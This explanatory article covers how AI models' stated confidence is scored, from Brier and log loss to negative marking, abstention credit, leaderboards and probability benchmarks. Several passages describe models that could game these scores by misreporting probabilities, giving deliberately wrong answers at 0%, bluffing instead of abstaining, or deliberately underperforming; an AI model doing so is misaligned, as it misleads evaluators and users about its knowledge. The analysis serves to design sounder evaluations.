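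The two rules can rank models differently. Suppose a fourth model puts 0.40 on A and 0.60 on B. Its log loss is 0.92, better than model 1's, because it gives the correct answer more probability. But its Brier score is 0.720, worse than model 1's, because the Brier score also depends on the other options and penalizes concentrating the error on one of them. Shuford and Brown point out that with more than two options, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the correct answer. Which ranking is fairer depends on whether one strong false belief is worse than several weak ones.

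The bigger practical difference is how the rules treat extreme confidence. One wrong answer at 100% adds at most 2 points to the total Brier score, but it makes the average log loss of an entire test infinite. This matters for language models, which usually state whole percentages and can easily write 0 or 100. *Score with scoring rules* (Decision Science News, 2009) repeats a story that the Stanford professor Ron Howard scored final exams by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, so a student who gave that option a probability of zero would earn minus infinity. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes similar exams, in which students must assign a probability to every option, as an established practice in some decision analysis programs.

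The usual way to limit log loss is to set a floor on the probabilities. Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty, which limits the log loss to 6.9. Shuford and Brown did not allow answers below 0.01. They also rescaled the score so that an even split earned zero. On a two-option question, the maximum was then about 15 points and the minimum about −85, so a student who knew nothing but claimed to be certain would lose 35 points on average. Schlag and colleagues note that a log score with a floor is no longer strictly proper, though this affects only beliefs close to the ends of the scale. Testers who use log loss should report the floor, because a few confident mistakes can make up most of the average.

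### What makes up a Brier score

When a test collects only an answer and a confidence, the Brier score is the average of the one-event version, (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Murphy showed in 1973 that such an average can be split into three parts. Group the answers by stated probability. Let *wₖ* be the share of answers in group *k*, *qₖ* their stated probability, *aₖ* the share of them that are right, and *ā* the overall accuracy. Then

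Brier score = Σ*wₖ*(*qₖ* − *aₖ*)² − Σ*wₖ*(*aₖ* − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, or how far accuracy in each group differs from overall accuracy, and lowers the loss. The third depends only on how many answers are right and reflects how difficult the questions are for that model. It is largest when half the answers are right.

The flat, graded and inflated models from the ten-answer example each got six answers right, so the difficulty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three.

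| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model (60% on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Graded model (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Inflated model (95% or 85%) | 0.1125 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.3125 |

The graded model's answers are 80% right in one group and 40% right in the other. Each rate is 0.2 away from the average, so the discrimination term is 0.2² = 0.04. The inflated model has the same discrimination, but it overstates its probabilities by 0.15 in one group and 0.45 in the other. The squares of these errors average 0.1125, which makes its score worse than even the flat model's. If a tester corrected the inflated model's stated probabilities, it would also score 0.20.

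The difficulty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different tests. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists often report a skill score instead, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast. Against a reference that always states 60%, the graded model is 17% better and the inflated model is 30% worse. Dividing by the reference forecast's score generally makes the skill score improper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

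Brier scores aren't comparable between models that supply their own answers, even if the questions are the same. Each model is forecasting whether its own answer is right, which is a different event for each model. A model that is right 10% of the time and always states 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, better than the graded model's 0.20, though it answers far fewer questions correctly. Scoring the probabilities for every option avoids this, because all the models are then forecasting the same events.

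Expected calibration error resembles the miscalibration term, but with absolute differences in place of squares:

ECE = Σ*wₖ*|*aₖ* − *qₖ*|.

When models report many different probabilities, testers sort the probabilities into ranges, often ten, and *qₖ* becomes the average confidence in each range. ECE has no term for discrimination, so the flat and graded models both score zero. The graded model could report 60% for everything and still score zero.

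On a short test, a model can even lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it correctly believes that five of its answers each have an 80% chance of being right and that another five each have a 40% chance. If it reports those probabilities, its expected ECE is 14.8 points, because the number of right answers in each group varies by chance. If it reports 60% for every answer, the chance variation in the two groups partly cancels, and its expected ECE is 10.9 points. The Brier score, where lower is also better, correctly favors the honest report, with an expected 0.20 against 0.24.

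In an even simpler case, each range contains only one answer. ECE is then the average absolute error, so a model that estimates a 70% chance of being correct gets a better expected score by stating 100%. For these reasons, ECE is not a proper score. It is useful for describing how a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy, but ranking or rewarding models by ECE alone gives them an incentive to report probabilities that conceal which answers they estimate are likely to be wrong.

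### Answers that a model knows are wrong

The Brier score has a serious flaw when a model chooses both the answer and the confidence, because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. Asked how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, a model could answer "three" and state a probability of 0%. Because the answer is wrong, the Brier score is 0, the best possible. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%, gets a worse score of 0.25.

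This doesn't contradict the proof, because the honest report is still the best one for any given answer. But the expected loss from an honest report, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, so a model that can choose its answer can lower its expected loss by choosing one that is certainly wrong. Model 3 could do this on the four-option question. Its best answer, B at 50%, has an expected loss of 0.25, while C at 0.5% has one of 0.005. The tester can prevent this by fixing the statement to be judged or by asking for probabilities on all options. Brier's formula required mutually exclusive categories that cover every possibility, so a model cannot give 0% to all of them.

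For questions that have no list of options, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the confidence score with a point for being right. They designed the combination as a reward for training language models:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

A right answer at 100% earns 1, a wrong answer at 0% earns 0, and a wrong answer at 100% earns −1. To find the expected reward, subtract the expected Brier loss from the probability of earning the point:

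*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any answer, the best report is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. Pairing a less likely answer with a dishonest number can't do better, because that answer has a smaller *p*² and misreporting its probability only lowers the expected reward further. Model 3's expected reward would be 0.25 for answering B at 50% and almost 0 for answering C at 0.5%.

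The same repair fails with log loss. Under honest reporting, the expected value of a point for correctness minus log loss is

*p* − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the model's belief about whether it is right, calculated with natural logarithms. At *p* = 0.5 the entropy is 0.69, so the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would earn more, a reward of 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a 0% probability that it is right. The table compares the three schemes for a model that always reports honestly.

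| Chance that the answer is right | Expected Brier loss alone | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, a model scores better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong whenever its best real answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This could be most of the time on difficult questions. Damani and colleagues attribute this failure to log loss having no upper limit, and show that the repair works with any bounded proper rule if the point for correctness carries enough weight.

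As *p* rises from 0, the expected Brier loss *p*(1 − *p*) initially rises at a rate of 1, so correctness needs a weight of at least 1 to offset it. With a weight of 0.5, the expected reward would be *p*² − 0.5*p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%. The model would then again do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong, for a reward of 0. The expected log loss rises infinitely fast near zero, so no weight is enough. If the model could state only probabilities from 1% to 99%, however, a weight of about 4.6 would be enough.

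This repair brings back some of the luck of pass/fail grading because it adds a point for correctness. On the question whose answer is A, model 1 gets 1 − 0.72² = 0.48 for its lucky guess at 28%, and model 3 gets −0.25 for its near miss at 50%, which reverses their order from when all four options counted. Model 3, which is better informed, would come out ahead only over many questions, with an expected 0.25 per question against 0.08 for model 1. Damani and colleagues still use a single answer and confidence because scoring every possible answer is generally impractical.

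### What a proper score cannot guarantee

The proofs assume that the respondent tries to get the best expected score, but many incentives reward something else. Suppose a model passes a test only if its Brier score on the last question is 0.05 or lower, and it assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right. If it honestly states 70%, its score will be 0.09 or 0.49, and it will fail either way. If it states 80%, it will pass whenever the answer is right. Shuford and Brown warned that pass marks and prizes could distort students' answers in this way.

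Savage raised the same concern about students competing for a single prize. Suppose a contestant has ten answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. Stating 100% on all of them worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.10. But 35% of the time all ten will be right, and the contestant will get a perfect score that no rival who states 90% can match. If only the top model in a public ranking gets attention, developers could have a similar reason to prefer overconfidence.

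Schlag and colleagues stress that when scores are paid in money, the standard rules bring out honest beliefs only from people who care about the average payment and not about how much it varies. Someone who dislikes risk can make the two possible Brier payments more equal by moving the report toward 50%. Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would avoid this, but small payments give people little reason to think hard. Even with a large payment, the Brier score gives only a weak incentive for precision, because a report 10 percentage points away from the true belief worsens the expected score by just 0.01.

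A scoring rule may have no influence on the probabilities a language model reports. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish using scoring rules to encourage honest forecasts from using them to evaluate existing forecasts. A tester who collects a finished model's probabilities and calculates their Brier score is only evaluating them, because the model never receives the score and so cannot respond to it. Describing the rule in the prompt would encourage honesty only if the model tended to pursue scores described to it and could work out which report was best. Savage doubted that most ordinary people would understand a rule containing squares or logarithms without training. And if a model is deliberately underperforming because it has some other goal, a proper score does not make honesty its best strategy.

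A model can report its probabilities honestly and still know nothing. If it gives each answer to a four-option question 25%, its Brier score is 0.75 every time. A proper score still rewards learning, but it distributes the reward differently from an ordinary test. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 60% improves the expected mark on an ordinary test by 0.1, as does raising it from 90% to 100%. The expected one-event Brier loss falls by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.09 in the second. Shuford and Brown found a similar pattern for the log score, and concluded that earning the same reward under it takes a higher level of mastery.

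A respondent's probabilities can be informative even when they score badly. Savage imagined an expert who always gives a very small probability to the event that happens, and never to any other event. Such a "perfect fool" would have a terrible score, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict events as well as if the expert knew everything. Proper scores are calculated from the probabilities as stated, so a tester who wants to know how much information those probabilities contain should also check whether a simple correction improves them.

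Finally, no scoring rule can score a probability until the outcome is known. Savage gave the example of a geologist whose advice decides whether a company drills for oil. If the geologist says there is no oil and the company doesn't drill, nobody finds out whether the advice was right. Similarly, if a programmer discards every patch that a model gives less than a 20% chance of passing, without running the tests, the programmer will have no evidence about whether those low probabilities were accurate.

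## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for "I don't know"

A tester can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers, without collecting any probabilities. Exam boards have long done this and call it negative marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that AI testers should do the same. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. As an example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

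The paper traces such errors first to the text a model learns from. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the paper argues that this often fails because nearly every test rewards guessing.

### Why a guess always beats abstaining

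Under pass/fail grading, someone who guesses a person's birthday without knowing anything about it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The expected score is about 0.003 for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible replies and that at least one reply other than an abstention is correct. The probabilities that the model gives to each of these replies being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a probability above zero and therefore a positive expected score. Letting a model search the web doesn't change this, because guessing is still better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

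Suppose an honest model and a bluffing model can both correctly answer 80 of 100 four-option questions. The honest model abstains on the other 20 and scores 80. The bluffing model guesses on them and averages 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a score of 85. A developer who keeps whichever model scores higher will keep the bluffing one. The proof concerns only the best way to take a test, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from this pressure.

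Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam, and the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Nine use pass/fail grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

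The ten are not a random sample. Some come from HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests, a few of which accept "I don't know". But developers mostly advertise results from tests like the ten. For this reason, the paper does not propose another hallucination test. A model that learned to abstain would do well on that test but lose points on the others.

### Stating a confidence target

The proposal is to keep the existing tests and change how they are marked. Each question comes with a confidence target *t*, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model gives its answer a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

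*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model is more confident than the target. The table shows the expected score for answering at three targets. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.)

| Target | Penalty for an error | Model is 60% sure | Model is 80% sure | Model is 95% sure |
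|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A target of 0 carries no penalty, which is ordinary pass/fail grading. On a four-option test, a target of 0.25 gives a penalty of one third, so a blind guess scores zero on average. At that target, a model that can rule out even one option should still guess.

Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some AI researchers had also done this before 2025, but mostly in specialized hallucination tests and without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests such as SWE-bench to state a confidence target in their instructions. Otherwise, how cautious a model should be depends on a number it isn't given. With a stated target, one model can adjust to each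 target and be the best at all of them.

### Checking behavior at several targets

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at every target, it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above that target. A tester can check for this by repeating the test with different targets and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two conditions. At target *t*, more than a share *t* of the model's answers should be right, and fewer than a share *t* of the questions it declines should be ones it would have got right.

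If the flat (60% on everything), graded (80% or 40%) and inflated (95% or 85%) models from the earlier ten-answer example act on their stated probabilities, their total scores are as follows.

| Target | Flat model | Graded model | Inflated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Pass/fail grading does not distinguish the three models. At a target of 0.75, the inflated model still answers every question and loses 12 points for its four errors. The flat model meets both of Wu and colleagues' conditions at all these targets, but it never scores higher than the graded model because it cannot withhold answers selectively.

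Kalai and colleagues prefer this kind of test to asking for a number, partly because numbers sound odd in conversation, as when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. Checking behavior also avoids having to infer a model's confidence from the probability of any one wording, which is hard because there can be a vast number of ways to phrase a correct reply.

They also criticize the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam. A model that always invents an answer and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet many users would ignore the warning and believe the answer. The objection is weaker against a reward that also counts correctness, like the one in the previous section, because a wrong answer at 0% scores no higher than "I don't know".

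### From targets to the Brier score

A single target shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. At *t* = 0.75, a model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and it gets 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. It abstains and gets 0 whether it is 74% or 5% sure. Adding a second target narrows the range. If a model answers at 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence is between the two.

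The tester could ask the question at every possible target, but this is unnecessary if the model states a probability. Stating *q* amounts to answering at every target below *q* and abstaining at every target above it, so the tester can work out the score at each target and take the average.

The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so it helps to multiply all the scores at each target by 1 − *t* first. A right answer then earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and abstaining still earns 0. This doesn't change the best decision at any target, because all three scores have been multiplied by the same positive number. With the targets spread evenly from 0 to 1, only those below *q* contribute, and the averages are

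right answer: ∫₀^*q* (1 − *t*) d*t* = *q* − *q*²/2

wrong answer: −∫₀^*q* *t* d*t* = −*q*²/2.

With *a* again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both fit the formula *aq* − *q*²/2. The combined reward from the previous section, correctness minus the Brier score, is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)² = 2*aq* − *q*²,

because *a*² = *a*. The average over all targets is exactly half of this. For example, a right answer stated at 80% averages 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, and its combined reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer at 80% averages −0.32 and has a combined reward of −0.64. The expected average for an honest report is *p*²/2, half of the *p*² found earlier.

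The two methods are therefore closely related. Negative marking tests whether the model's confidence is above one chosen threshold, and scoring a stated probability this way tests it against every threshold at once.

The result depends on how much weight each target gets. Wu and colleagues, who use the average as a reward in training, show that any weighting that covers all the targets gives a strictly proper scoring rule. Equal weights give the Brier score, and weights concentrated near 0 and 1 give a version of the log score. Skipping the rescaling puts more weight on high targets. A right answer then scores *q* on average and a wrong one scores *q* + ln(1 − *q*), which is minus infinity for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

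The derivation assumes that the model would give the same answer at every target. In practice, it might do better to give a vaguer answer when the target is high, for example "in autumn" instead of a date. A single answer with a single probability doesn't allow for this, but behavioral calibration as Kalai and colleagues define it does, since the model is supposed to give the most useful reply that meets the target.

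### How leaderboards treat "I don't know"

The best-known ranking that penalizes errors is AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the score is

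100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the confidence target is 0.5. The prompt's only guidance on this is that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% compared with 36% for Claude, but they gave more wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so about half of all its replies were wrong and its net score was around −10.

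Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, in early November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that about 22% of its replies were wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but scored higher because it declined more often.

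Other rankings still mostly give no credit for declining to answer. The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests, includes several with plain pass/fail grading, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. The index uses two measures from AA-Omniscience instead of its net score: accuracy, weighted at 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%.

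This combination has no fixed confidence threshold for answering. For a model that has made no errors so far, an extra error lowers the score by 0.5/(1 − accuracy) times as much as an extra right answer raises it. If the model's accuracy is 20%, the penalty is 0.63 and it should answer when its confidence is above 38%. At 60% accuracy, the penalty is 1.25 and the threshold rises to 56%. Choosing well would require knowing the model's overall accuracy.

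Artificial Analysis has a separate ranking for models that make decisions, called the Decision Index. It includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline.

### Announcing the penalty in the prompt

Negative marking can change a trained model's behavior only if the model is told the penalty and responds to it. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on how well this works.

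*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Asked plainly, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. The researchers then asked it to state its confidence, gave it five principles about honesty and responsibility, and told it the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

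Removing the payoffs from this prompt raised the share of questions answered to 76% and the share of wrong answers to 43%, so announcing the payoffs had an effect. Removing the request for a confidence number made the model overcautious, and it answered only 25% of the questions. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had unpredictable results. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and the small model Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

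The models did not respond to the payoffs in the way that would maximize their expected score. In a further test with GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which should have stopped the model from answering unless it was more than 99% sure. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the share to 28.5%. But because a right answer earned only 1 point, the model should have abstained every time, and it still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before.

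In theory, a penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are interchangeable. Subtracting 0.4 from every payoff in the original scheme gives 0.6 for a right answer, −1.4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the threshold is still 70%. The models evidently treated the two differently, which may explain why another study found that penalties had almost no effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 and always set the score for abstaining at 0. These models answered nearly every question at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made little difference.

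Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Every model still scored below 0, the score for never answering, because the models' stated probabilities were too high. In Zong and colleagues' main comparison, applying a threshold afterwards worked slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini, with 32% of answers wrong instead of 36% at the same number of answers. It worked slightly worse for one of the other two models and clearly worse for the other.

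The newest model in either study dates from early 2026, and several of the models were small, so current models may respond better. Training with announced targets does not necessarily solve the problem. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on math problems with a random target in each prompt and rewarded it using the penalty formula. The model learned to refuse more often, but it did so about equally at every target, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

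### Arbitrary targets and overcautious models

An obvious objection to negative marking is that somebody has to choose the penalty, and that choice can determine which model ranks first. With the actual penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. If the models had given the same answers, Fable would lead by about 68 to 59 with no penalty, and Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2 with a penalty of 3. The two would tie at a penalty of a little over 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 35%.

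Kalai and colleagues accept that targets are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm differs between a trivia quiz and a medical question, and between groups of users. They argue that an arbitrary target, even one chosen at random, is fair if everyone can see it. But fairness to the models doesn't help a user choose between them, since a ranking at a target of 0.9 may not apply to someone who can easily check the answers. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets users apply their own penalty. Averaging over all targets still requires someone to decide how much weight each one gets.

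The other common objection is that a model can score well by answering very few questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 on the original AA-Omniscience and come fourth out of 36. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% right, ranked above GPT-5, which got 39% right, because Haiku was wrong much less often. The researchers suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence target to a third.

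A model that never answers may deserve a high rank. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user would have been at least as well off with no answers as with those of the 33 models that didn't score above zero. The ranking is misleading only if readers take it as a measure of knowledge. Accuracy on this test doesn't reliably measure knowledge either, since a model that abstains may have known the answer.

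To separate caution from ignorance, Zong and colleagues ask a model again whenever it abstains and require its best guess. With their full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A model that abstained at random would withhold both at the same rate. About four in five of GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses were wrong.

Even with a sensible target and a second guess, each question still has only three possible results: right, wrong or "I don't know". The scheme penalizes a date that is off by one day as much as one that is off by a century, and it has no separate category for hedging or asking what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy, since it at least lets the model say that it doesn't know.

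## What tests that ask for probabilities have found

A stated probability can express doubt that "right", "wrong" or "I don't know" can't. Researchers have collected these probabilities for exam questions, real events that had not yet happened, and software tasks that a model was about to attempt or had just finished.

### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results from ConfidenceBench, the benchmark with the 0-to-100 prompt described earlier. It has 200 four-option questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model. The researchers keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

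- Spatial questions involve picturing objects as they move. In one, someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
- Mathematics questions are calculations in which a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word-lookup questions ask for things like the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
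- "Unknowable" questions depend on having seen something in particular, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

Each of 15 models answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered each question once, with internet access and a one-minute limit. The score is the Brier score of the chosen answer, so a guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% gets 0.1875.

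| | Right answers | Brier score | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 9.6 |
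| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. It ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first for calibration. But the two are effectively tied on the Brier score, since Opus leads only before rounding and the standard deviation between runs was 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. On expected calibration error, GPT-5 Standard is very slightly ahead of both.

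Five models scored worse than the guesser's 0.1875. This is weaker evidence of poor probabilities than it seems, because scoring only the chosen answer favors a model that is usually wrong and gives its answers low probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.4% of its answers right. If it had stated 69.4% every time, it would have scored 0.212, still worse than the guesser. It scored 0.213, so its probabilities were about as useful as a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy. It gave nearly all its answers a probability of either about 25% or more than 80%.

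On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25%, as if guessing blindly, but they were right far more often than that. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right. General knowledge may have helped the models pick likelier options, since a kiosk, for example, is more likely to be green than pink. The scoring penalizes this success, because a lower Brier score is better and a model that is right 40% of the time but states 25% has an expected score of 0.26. It would still score 0.24 if it accurately stated 40%, while a blind guesser who states 25% gets 0.19.

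Refusals complicate the results for some models. When a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer and a confidence of 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on word-lookup questions, usually because the model wouldn't reproduce copyrighted text, so the 25% doesn't reflect any doubt the model expressed.

With 200 questions, a model that gets 76% right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Running the same questions three times doesn't reduce this error. One volunteer is too few to represent people in general. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

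### Questions with an exact true probability

Ordinary questions can't show whether any single stated probability was right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using fictional cases. A program generates each case at random, hides part of it and describes the rest in a short memo. The researchers know how likely every hidden state is. To find the true probability of an outcome, they add up the probabilities of all the states that would produce the memo, then work out what share of that total leads to the outcome.

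They built three such worlds. In one, the model predicts whether a scientific paper will be accepted, and in another, whether a company will default on its debts. The third concerns an AI worker that may have leaked a secret letter of the alphabet. In half of the cases, the worker puts the secret letter at a fixed place in a 16-letter file name whose other letters are random. Suppose the memo says that the secret is between A and H, and the letter at that place is H. If the worker leaked the secret, a letter from A to H was certain to be there. If it didn't, the chance was 8 in 26. The two cases were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of a leak is

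1/(1 + 8/26) = 26/34 = 0.765.

The models don't know the rule. They see 25 other memos with their outcomes, but not the true probabilities, and have to work out what matters. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probability *p* and the stated probability *q*:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the expected extra log loss from stating *q* instead of the true probability, and it doesn't depend on luck. If the true probability is 0.765, stating 95% always gives a penalty of 0.20. Under ordinary log loss, stating 95% would score better than stating the true probability whenever there had been a leak, by 0.05 to 0.27. Averaging over many cases would cancel out the luck, but the average would still include loss from the cases' unavoidable uncertainty, so someone without the true probabilities couldn't tell how much of a bad score the model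 could have avoided.

Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary language models and eight decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the most accurate probabilities on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the most accurate on the other two subjects. Decision models were usually much cheaper, and they produced 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and quality.

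More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, started ahead of Jev but got worse, going from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a model that ignored the memo and always stated the overall acceptance rate of 24%, which would score about 0.36 based on the paper's figures for this world.

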